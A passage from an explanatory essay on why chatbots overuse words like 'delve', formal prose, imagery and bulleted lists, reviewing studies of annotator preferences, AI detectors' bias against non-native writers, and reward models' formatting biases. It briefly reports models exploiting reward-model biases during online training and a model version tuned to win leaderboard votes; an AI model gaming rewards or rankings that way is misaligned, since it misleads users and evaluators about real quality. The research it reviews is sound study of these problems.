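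The evidence for the mixture is therefore thin, strongest for a formal manner and weakest for "delve", the word Hern set out to explain. Annotators may also prefer formal answers because they associate them with education, as people in many countries do. Their own dialect would then matter much less.

### Writers taken for machines

The similarity between formal African English and chatbot prose matters even if annotators didn't cause it. Graham treated "delve" as equally suspicious in anyone's email, but the word is weaker evidence of chatbot use when the sender would often use it anyway.

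Chooi's counts are too small to measure this, but they can illustrate it. Suppose that 20% of the emails Graham receives come from a chatbot that uses "delve" at Llama 3.1 Instruct's rate. The chatbot uses the word about 16 times as often as the American corpus does, so seeing it in an American's email raises the probability that a chatbot wrote the email to about 80%. The chatbot uses it only about 4 times as often as the Nigerian corpus does, so in a Nigerian's email it raises the probability to about 50%. A reader who applies the American figure to everyone will wrongly accuse Nigerians much more often than Americans.

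Software can make similar mistakes. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven widely used AI detectors repeatedly classified essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written, but judged native speakers' essays more accurately. According to The Pan African Review, they warned that detectors could penalise people whose language is more predictable or less varied. Olang' thinks his schooling made his writing more predictable, because it taught him to write consistent, balanced sentences. Newer detectors may be more accurate.

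Chooi suggests that if annotators pass on their style to chatbots, detectors trained to recognise chatbot prose may also wrongly flag people who write like the annotators. Without knowing how Meta trained Llama, researchers could test this by running detectors on human writing from several countries and seeing whether false positives are more frequent where annotation work is common. A higher rate there wouldn't prove that annotators had influenced the models, since schools in those countries may teach a style that chatbots learned from books.

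Accusations of AI use can be hard to resolve. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir wrote the story that made him the Caribbean regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The Pan African Review describes the case of Jerry Falade, a Nigerian writer in the United States. His agents withdrew his first novel during an auction, reportedly after an offer of more than $2 million, saying they could no longer authenticate how he had developed it. Falade denies using AI to write the book and says that racial bias shaped the response. Neither accusation has been proved true or false.

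The word "delve" may only indicate where a writer went to school. The Pan African Review recommends that publishers, schools and employers never punish someone solely because of a detector score or a suspicious word. It advises them to look at research files, the document's editing history and drafts, which can show how the text developed, and to give the writer a chance to respond.

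## Whether models imitate prose that sounds educated

One hypothesis is that raters, whether in Lagos or Chicago, may prefer formal answers because they sound as if an educated person wrote them. Raters in a hurry may judge answers by features that usually accompany good writing, such as learned words, balanced sentences and, in fiction, literary imagery. Preference training would then make these features more frequent, whether or not the ideas are good.

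Juzek and Ward suggested in their 2024 paper that annotators may favor words that sound educated. They pointed out that annotators are often underpaid, stressed and short of time, and that noticing a word is quicker than assessing an argument. Juzek and Ward doubt that annotators saw many scientific abstracts. They think it more likely that annotators rated academic writing in general, and that their preferences carried over to the abstracts ChatGPT writes.

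The hypothesis amounts to an extra term in the reward:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \gamma \, s(y)$$

Here $u(y)$ is again the answer's real usefulness, $s(y)$ measures how many signs of education it contains, and γ is the weight that judges give to those signs. If γ is positive, judges will prefer whichever of two equally useful answers sounds more educated. Unlike a preference for familiar text, this term can make a rare word common.

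Pretraining text may make a model sound educated without any influence from judges, if developers favour books, papers and edited articles when they choose it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only copied edited prose would use learned words about as often as that prose does. Llama 3.2 Instruct used hundreds of words more often than people did in medical abstracts, which were already formal.

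### Abstracts with more of the suspect words

In a 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward tested whether raters prefer the words that Llama uses more often after post-training. They asked Llama 3.2 Instruct to write 500 versions of each of 50 medical abstracts from a list of keywords. They kept only versions of 90 to 110 words, and discarded any that contained one of the 21 focal words, since raters might already have learned to dislike "delve". This left 8,710 versions.

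Juzek and Ward then scored each version by adding up the percentage increase of every word in it from Llama's base model to its Instruct model, and dividing the total by 1,000. "Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, added 1.16 points, while "of", which rose by 2%, added 0.002. For each abstract, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of similar length, and they used the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

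Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, so that they would resemble the annotators whom AI companies hire. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each was asked to judge 20 of the pairs and complete some checks on attention and language ability. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the participants: 158 who failed an attention check, 18 who answered too fast and 11 who completed too few items. The others supplied 4,039 usable ratings.

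In those ratings, the richer version won by 52.4% to 47.6%. This is highly significant on a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats the ratings as independent, and they came from only 213 people who all judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested whether the preference differed from 0%, when they should have tested whether it differed from 50%. The model's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49.3% to 55.5%. The best estimate is therefore a slight preference for the richer version, but the experiment doesn't rule out no preference at all.

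The exclusions may also have removed the people the hypothesis is about. An attention check was an instruction in the middle of an abstract to click the left button, and someone who misses it is probably skimming, as a badly paid annotator might. The participants earned about $15 an hour, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they couldn't ethically reproduce annotators' working conditions. They did allow some skimming, since they excluded ratings for speed only when they took less than 40% of the minimum time needed to read the text, so they could check whether the faster of the remaining raters preferred the richer versions more strongly, as the hypothesis predicts.

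Besides skimming, Juzek and Ward consider age and dialect as explanations. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so preference training may have accelerated an ordinary change between generations. The experiment can't separate the three explanations, because its participants were 30 years old on average and it had no comparison group of older people or of Americans. The two versions of an abstract may also have differed in sentence structure, although Juzek and Ward saw no clear pattern when they looked through the pairs.

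### "Nuanced" and "delve"

The word "nuanced" went against the trend. Raters chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out and put people off.

The scoring method may be partly responsible. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a richer version, so an otherwise plain abstract could count as rich because of that one word. This could explain a lack of preference for those versions, but raters actually disliked them. Judging from the averages, only about eight of the 30 pairs contained "nuanced", and Juzek and Ward hadn't planned to examine them separately, so the reversal may be due to chance.

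Their 2024 paper reports a similar result for "delve". They showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5, one with at least three focal words and one with none, and asked them to choose between the two. Overall, people slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference wasn't significant. Juzek and Ward then looked separately at the 15 pairs in which one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence. People chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, significantly more often than chance (p = 0.023). In the remaining 15 pairs, they chose the abstract with focal words about 52% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from chance.

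Juzek and Ward suggest that participants had heard that ChatGPT overuses "delve" and had become wary of the word. They also identify a flaw in the experiment: ChatGPT had to use the words it was given, so it might use "surpasses" in an abstract that compared nothing. People may have rejected some of those abstracts because they made less sense. In their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward avoided this problem by choosing among versions that Llama had written without required words.

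### Judges who overlook errors

The hypothesis also assumes that judges don't examine the content closely. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual or language errors. One bad answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

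The judges were 377 American crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and two language models. Wu and Aji converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings, a chess rating system equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
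| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowdworkers barely penalised factual errors. Their ratings imply that they would choose the long correct answer over the long one with major errors about 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. They also rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy alone, they rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones (955 and 963).

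But the crowdworkers barely penalised bad grammar either. Their ratings for answers with grammar mistakes and for fluent false answers were only ten points apart. If they had been judging by polish, the answers with mistakes should have scored much lower than the fluent false ones. This looks more like inattention than a taste for good prose. The experts clearly preferred a correct answer in bad English to a false one in good English. Only the two language models rated the fluent false answers higher, and newer models have long since replaced both.

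Wu and Aji's experiment therefore supports the assumption that many judges don't check content. It doesn't show that judges reward words that sound educated, because none of the 12 kinds of answer used fancier words than the others. The expert ratings are also rough, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

### Trained writers and other readers

If people mistake polish for quality mainly because they are hurried or inexperienced, trained writers should be less impressed by chatbot prose than other readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two groups. For the study, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received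 the same instructions and examples.

The same 28 writers and 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain then judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In a second round, the AI passages came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on the complete works of 30 of the authors.

| Judges | Chose the prompted model's passage as better written | Chose the fine-tuned model's passage as better written |
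|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Other graduates | 57% | 70% |

The study gives the first column as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds and exaggerates the gap.

The first column fits the hypothesis. The graduates liked prose that the trained writers disliked. They were native speakers from Britain and America, so neither an African dialect nor unfamiliarity with English explains their preference. They agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so a shared taste can't explain much of that preference.

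The second column is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Fine-tuning removed most of the features that software uses to detect chatbot prose. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If the graduates had liked the AI passages because of their tics, removing the tics should have made those passages less popular, but their share rose from 57% to 70%. The model also learned much about each author's style from fine-tuning, which could have outweighed the loss of the tics. Still, general readers evidently can prefer a model's prose without them.

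The trained writers probably objected to some of the tics. They were less likely to choose prompted passages with higher Pangram scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) probably draws on the same experiment, since it describes the same numbers of passages. It counts the majority verdict for each pair, and on that measure the gap between experts and lay readers fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after fine-tuning. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornamental language that experts had used to tell the passages apart.

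Other studies also find a divide between ordinary readers and literary experts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which ordinary readers rated AI writing above human writing and two in which literary experts preferred professional writers. In one of the first pair, the human writers included Shakespeare. The paper also models each reader's verdict as a weighted sum of textual features. One group, composed largely of lay readers, gave weight to sentence complexity and varied vocabulary, as the hypothesis predicts. But that group also valued readability, which elaborate prose tends to reduce.

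### Model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, so how models rate prose can matter as much as how people do. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) collected 4,729 comparisons of writing quality from five datasets, four judged by experts and one by the public. It tested how often models' verdicts matched the human ones, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

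| Judge | All five datasets | Human and AI versions of the same kind of text | AI drafts and edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 37.8% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 39.8% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 41.4% |
| Skywork reward model | 60.5% | 90.3% | 54.2% |
| Reward model trained on experts' edits | 74.3% | 99.8% | 72.6% |

GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI version to the human one that experts had judged better. Random guessing would score about 50%, so its score of 7.5% must reflect a consistent preference. The newer model o3 mostly chose the human text, but it disagreed with the experts on the edited drafts, as did GPT-4o and o1. The experts had cut clichés, purple prose and needless explanation from those drafts, and the models may have preferred the text with these left in. They may also have recognised and favoured their own kind of prose.

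Skywork, an ordinary reward model of the kind developers use in RLHF, chose the human text 90.3% of the time. So a reward model can be biased towards jargon or formatting without preferring AI prose overall. All the general-purpose models in this comparison are at least a year old, and current ones may give different results.

The public verdicts came from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The reward model trained on experts' edits matched these users' choices 51.0% of the time, no better than chance. This means that a chatbot trained on ordinary users' preferences would learn little of what expert editors value. It doesn't prove that Arena users like ornament, because they probably chose many answers for their content.

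One comparison suggests what language models may reward when they judge writing. A language model compared a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with a model-written version of the scene. Ernaux describes the mirrored walls, the sophisticated clientele and the resentment at being treated with contempt for not being chic enough to eat à la carte. In the model-written version, the narrator realises that social class has become visible, "manifested in a pot of yogurt, in the waitress's averted eyes". The judge preferred this version for its emotional depth and imagery, and criticised Ernaux's descriptions as literal.

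### Overloaded imagery in fiction

In fiction, a striking image can impress a judge as quickly as a learned word does in an essay. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story by an unreleased model that he described as good at creative writing. Opinions were divided, but the novelist Jeanette Winterson liked it. In *hydrogen jukeboxes*, nostalgebraist recounts giving the same prompt to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and getting a story in a remarkably similar style.

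The essay comes with a long list of tics that the two models share. It also quotes the commenter Coagulopath, who thinks R1 picks at random from 20 or 30 generic images, such as a shadow, an echo or a heartbeat. The first few seem impressive, but the model keeps producing such images. Coagulopath also noticed endless corrective contrasts.

Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, discusses the "eyeball kick", a term borrowed from Allen Ginsberg for a flashy move that immediately catches the reader's attention. A judge can notice one at a glance but needs longer to work out whether the image means anything or suits the story.

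In the essay, nostalgebraist guesses that the two companies arrived at the same style independently, because each trained its model on human judgements of literary quality in a fairly naive way. That would be the educated-prose hypothesis applied to fiction. The similarity could also have come from shared training text, perhaps including stories by older chatbots. Neither company has published enough about its training to settle the matter.

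Models also overuse imagery when asked to write badly. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) studied the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, whose entrants try to write the worst possible opening sentence for a novel. Models imitating the entries used even more similes, metaphors and onomatopoeia than the human entrants. This suggests that models either overuse imagery whatever the task or have learned that too much of it makes a sentence bad, which is correct in this case.

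There is little evidence that model judges reward such imagery. The verdict on Ernaux is only one example. When nostalgebraist asked several models to compare R1's story with OpenAI's, most agreed with him that R1's was better. But both stories were full of the same imagery, so the comparison doesn't show whether the judges liked it.

At least one group of developers now penalises the style explicitly. The scoring guide in *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, deducts up to 20 points for overwrought prose. Occasional strained metaphors lose 5 to 9 points, and prose that repeatedly sacrifices meaning for sound loses 15 or more. The guide shows that its developers expected the problem, but it doesn't show what their judge would have rewarded without the penalty.

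Researchers could test this by asking an editor to replace half the metaphors in a set of passages with plain statements and change nothing else. Hurried readers, trained writers and language models could then choose between the two versions. If the trained writers alone preferred the plainer version, the case for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

### Which predictions hold

Chatbots overuse only some markers of prestige, which is evidence against the idea that judges reward whatever sounds educated. They overuse nominalisations, long words and participial clauses. But the chatbots in *The Economist*'s comparison used fewer semicolons than the human writers did, and GPT-4o used agentless passives, which are typical of academic prose, about half as often as humans did. Some of the words that ChatGPT overused, such as "boasts" and "showcasing", sound more like advertising than academic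 writing. The em dash, which some readers regard as a mark of sophistication, has nearly disappeared from the newest versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

A narrower version of the hypothesis would fit these exceptions. Training can only amplify what the starting model already writes, and a hurried judge probably notices an unusual verb more readily than a semicolon. But this version can also fit almost any list of tics after the fact. A fairer test would ask people to rate how educated each of a few thousand words sounds, without mentioning chatbots, and then check whether the ratings predict which words Llama's Instruct version uses more often than its base version.

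The hypothesis also predicts that a marker will lose its appeal once it becomes notorious, because a word associated with chatbots no longer suggests an educated author. The evidence for this prediction is stronger. The Indian raters disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", and the raters in the later experiment may have felt the same way about "nuanced". ChatGPT also used "delves" less in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, which is consistent with the prediction.

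The change in raters' taste may not have caused the change in the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, less than four months after Graham's post about "delve", which left little time for annotators to turn against the word and for their new preferences to reach a model. Raters could also be avoiding "delve" because they associate it with chatbots, not because it has lost prestige more generally. Researchers could test this by asking raters, after they have made their choices, which words they associate with chatbots. If only the raters who name "delve" avoid it, that association is the reason.

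## Why answers come as bulleted lists, and what lists leave out

A hurried judge is more likely to notice a bulleted list than a scholarly word, because the list is visible before they read a sentence. If judges reward quick signs of quality, formatting should be among the first things they reward. Researchers can test this fairly directly by adding or removing bullets and bold type while leaving the words almost unchanged.

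### Formats that win comparisons

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first counted formats in existing preference data. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed verbalized sampling.) One dataset contained users' votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. Another came from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers GPT-4 wrote. In both datasets, the preferred answers were longer and more heavily formatted.

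| | People on Arena: preferred | People on Arena: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Answers with a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Answers with bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |

These counts don't show that formatting won the votes. If stronger chatbots happen to use more lists, answers with more lists will win more often even if voters don't care about lists.

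To separate the two, the researchers took answers from seven open models and removed one kind of formatting at a time. This gave them 200 pairs of otherwise identical answers for each format. A judge with no preference for formatting should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Chose bold type | Chose the list | Chose emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
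| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Almost all the judges preferred bold type, but they differed on lists and emojis, so a chatbot's formatting may depend on which reward model its developer used. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, showed no preference for lists but chose bold type nearly every time. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, and the retraining increased its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

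The percentages measure how often a format won, but not by how much. RLHF responds to the size of the reward gap, so a reward model that slightly prefers bold type in 98% of pairs may affect a chatbot less than one that strongly prefers it in 70%. Still, some margins must have been large enough to matter, since the researchers found cases in which bold type led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

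### How little biased data it takes

The same researchers then deliberately tried to create a preference for formatting. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They deleted every pair that contained the format they were studying, then put back a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer beat its unformatted copy. Finally, they trained a reward model on the mixture, starting from Llama 3 8B.

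| Biased pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model chose bold type | Reward model chose the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

If the shares refer to the original 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is only about 100 pairs. That was enough to make a reward model with no bias for or against lists choose them more than 70% of the time.

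The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn, though. The researchers had deleted all the other lists, so the reward model could learn about lists only from the added pairs, and the list won in every one. In ordinary preference data, many answers with lists lose because their content is worse, which would weaken the bias. The result is better evidence that reward models learn about formatting quickly than that 100 stray examples could bias a commercial one.

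Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more formatting. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning only and used relatively little formatting. They trained one copy with a single run of DPO on 60,000 prompts, and another with three rounds of 20,000 prompts, having the updated model write new answers for each round. After its first round, the second copy used about as much formatting as the first did after all 60,000 prompts, and it ended up using more. PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, also led to more formatting than the single run of DPO.

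Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to online training, in which the model keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score and so has more chances to exploit the reward model's biases. A weaker KL penalty probably contributed too. Each new round of DPO measured change from the latest model instead of the original one, which weakens the penalty just as a smaller β would. PPO started with a β of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the extra formatting came from online training.

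Deleting formatted answers from the preference data didn't solve the problem. A reward model trained on the remaining data still made Llama 3's Instruct version use more bold type and lists than before. Deleting every pair that contained bold type or a list also removed 57% of the data, and the resulting reward model was less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

The researchers got better results by training a reward model to score each answer separately for quality and formatting, and penalising any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This reduced how often the reward model chose bold type from 89% to 50.5%, and lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

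A target of 50% makes sense only if formatting adds nothing to an answer. If readers find a list easier to use, a reward model should score the list higher.

### People like the lists too

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models like lists more than people do by giving both the same pairs of answers. They studied five features that chatbots are known for: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any side effects of rewriting by GPT-4o should be present in both.

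One of their examples is an answer about the benefits of exercise. The plain version is a sentence that names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood. The structured version is a numbered list of the same benefits. In the version with jargon, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models, and to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acting as judges. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

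For lists, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it nearly as often. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on only 12.6% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half.

The jargon result also bears on the idea that judges reward prose that sounds educated, since the reward models favored technical language more than people did. But "hemodynamic homeostasis" is far more technical than "underscore", and a reader who dislikes the first may not mind the second.

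Some details of the experiment may have increased people's preference for lists. The instructions told participants to pay close attention to formatting, which ordinary users have no reason to do. The questions were single sentences from Arena, and many such questions have answers that are naturally lists, such as three benefits of exercise. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people would want bullets in an explanation or an argument.

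The researchers also looked for the source of the models' preferences in the Skywork collection, the preference data used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models amplified the annotators' moderate preference for lists into a nearly automatic one.

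For lists, that step isn't necessarily a mistake. Answers in the training data differ in content as well as layout, so a better answer without a list will often beat a worse one with a list. When Bharadwaj and colleagues held the content constant, people's preference for lists was much stronger than in the training data, while their preference for jargon was weaker. For jargon, the reward models had learned something people didn't want.

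Their fix was to train the reward models further on counterfactual examples, which are pairs of answers altered to change one feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. A list, for instance, would appear only in the losing answer. After this training, the reward models disagreed with people less about vagueness (by 22.8 percentage points), jargon (17.1) and length (3.4). Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench.

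For lists, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as an overcorrection, since the models' preference for lists had matched people's to begin with. The added examples taught the models to prefer answers without lists, even when the reader wants one. A better set of examples would favor lists for instructions and prose for explanations, but someone would have to decide which questions belong in each group.

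### How much of the preference is for length

Answers with lists also tend to be longer, so a vote for a bulleted answer could really be a vote for its length.

In August 2024, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a method called style control. Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, using a strength for each chatbot in place of a reward for each answer. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

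$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \sum_k w_k z_k)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the chatbots' strengths. The $z_k$ measure how much the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold elements, and the $w_k$ are the weights on those differences. The program estimates the strengths and weights together from all the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever chatbot wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage, and the estimated strength of a chatbot that writes long answers falls.

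Each difference is proportional. For length, it is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

A 20-token gap counts as about 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The program then rescales the differences to make the weights comparable.

| Feature | Weight when only formatting is included | Weight when length is included too |
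|---|---|---|
| Length | | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold type | 0.056 | 0.019 |

On Arena, the apparent preference for lists seems to be mostly a preference for longer answers. The weight for lists drops by almost three quarters once the model accounts for length. In an otherwise even contest, an answer with one extra unit of length would win 56% of the time, compared with 50.8% for one extra unit of lists.

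The effects of lists and length are hard to separate completely. A chatbot that starts a list may write more because it is easy to add another item, in which case the list causes part of the effect attributed to length. Length can also go with real quality, as LMSYS acknowledges, for example when an answer to a reasoning question shows its working. Style control then removes credit that the longer answer deserved.

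Lists have only a small weight on Arena, while participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment nearly always chose the list. Their preference of 89.5% corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.1, roughly 70 times Arena's weight of 0.031 per unit. The two experiments measured different things. When two answers have the same content, even a mild taste for lists can settle the choice. On Arena, one answer might be wrong or miss the point, and then few people choose based on the bullets.

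This matters for training because the Bradley–Terry model treats a mild preference that everyone shares the same as a strong one. Training a reward model on many pairs that differed only in layout would turn the mild preference into a very large reward. Pairs of answers from the same chatbot, which are common in preference data, are probably closer to this case than Arena's contests between different companies' models.

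Style control changed Arena's rankings considerably.

| Chatbot | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

All three chatbots in the top rows had shared sixth place. Many scores were close, so a small adjustment could move a chatbot several places. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

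AlpacaEval already had a similar correction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a regression to estimate GPT-4's verdicts without the influence of length. The corrected results agreed better with Arena's rankings, and making a chatbot more verbose no longer improved its results as much.

A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. The weight for emojis was almost zero, so Arena's voters, unlike GPT-4 Turbo, showed almost no preference for them. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that dropped in the adjusted ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human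 preference". Style control reduces the incentive for developers who want a high rank to train for whatever voters like.

Arena still uses style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique against two other biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes how its competing leaderboard controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

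These corrections change the rankings but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach it to prefer long, formatted answers.

### What four bullets leave out

The experiments with paired answers keep the content the same to measure the appeal of the layout. They therefore can't test a more serious complaint, that bullets change the content because a writer who lists several points can skip explaining how they relate.

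Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the town's swimming pool closed in August. Here is an invented answer:

> - **Equipment failure:** The main pump broke down on 4 August.
> - **Budget cuts:** The council halved the maintenance budget two years ago.
> - **Staffing:** The pool's only technician left in June, and the post is still vacant.
> - **Hot weather:** Record attendance in July put extra strain on the pump.

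Every bullet is true and relevant. Now suppose the chatbot has to answer in a paragraph that says which cause mattered most and how the causes affected one another:

> The pool closed mainly because of the budget cut. The council stopped paying for the pump's yearly service, so nobody replaced a worn bearing. The council also couldn't afford to hire a new technician, who would probably have heard the bearing grinding. The hot weather made the pump run longer hours and brought the breakdown forward by a few months, but a yearly service would have prevented the closure.

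The paragraph gives the same four causes but adds that the budget cut led to two of the others, the weather affected only the timing, and servicing the pump would have kept the pool open. The list gives the causes equal space and the same grammatical form, as if they contributed equally. A councillor who read only the list might buy a new pump and consider the matter closed, without seeing from the paragraph that the new pump will also need servicing.

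The same bullets could fit a different story. Perhaps the pump was so old that no service could have saved it, and the technician had told the council so before leaving. Then the maintenance budget would hardly matter, and the council should have replaced the pump in the spring. The two stories can't both be right, and the list doesn't help the reader choose between them.

That is convenient for the writer, because a list that doesn't rank the causes can't rank them wrongly. The paragraph is riskier, because its explanation fails if the bearing turns out to have been fine. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that preference data may not penalize vague answers because they are harder to prove false. An unranked list of causes may benefit in the same way. A rater who knows nothing about the pool can see that the bullets are sensible, but would have to investigate to find out whether the paragraph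 is right.

Complaints like this are older than chatbots. In *Strategic Stories*, a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article, Shaw, Brown and Bromiley objected to bullet points in business plans. They argued that the points are usually so generic that they could apply to any business. "Increase market share", for instance, would suit a bank as well as a bakery. They also argued that "bullets leave critical relationships unspecified". A plan might promise higher profits and more research without explaining whether the profits will pay for the research or the research will produce the profits.

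Their alternative was to write the plan as a story. According to *Strategic narratives in place of strategic plans*, a blog post about the article, the planner describes the situation, introduces the challenge and then explains how the company will resolve it. Writing a story helps planners see what they need to explain, because a gap in a story is noticeable. In the pool example, a writer who gets as far as "the council cut the budget, and then the pump broke" will notice that something is missing between the two events.

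Shaw and colleagues also claimed that lists are hard to remember. They cited cognitive psychologists' finding that people mainly recall the first and last items, and research on high school students that found the story-based style of *Time* and *Newsweek* best for learning. This argument applies less well to chatbots, because someone reading an answer on a screen can look at the third bullet again. The argument about missing relationships doesn't depend on memory, because rereading a list won't reveal connections it leaves out.

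A chatbot can state the connections in a list. The second bullet could have read "Budget cuts (the main cause): the council cancelled the pump's yearly service and left the technician's post vacant". A chatbot told to avoid bullets might still omit the connections, writing that there were several causes, that the pump broke down, that the council had also cut the budget and that, in addition, the weather was hot. This is the same list in prose, and it is harder to read. An instruction that only bans bullets may therefore not restore the missing reasoning.

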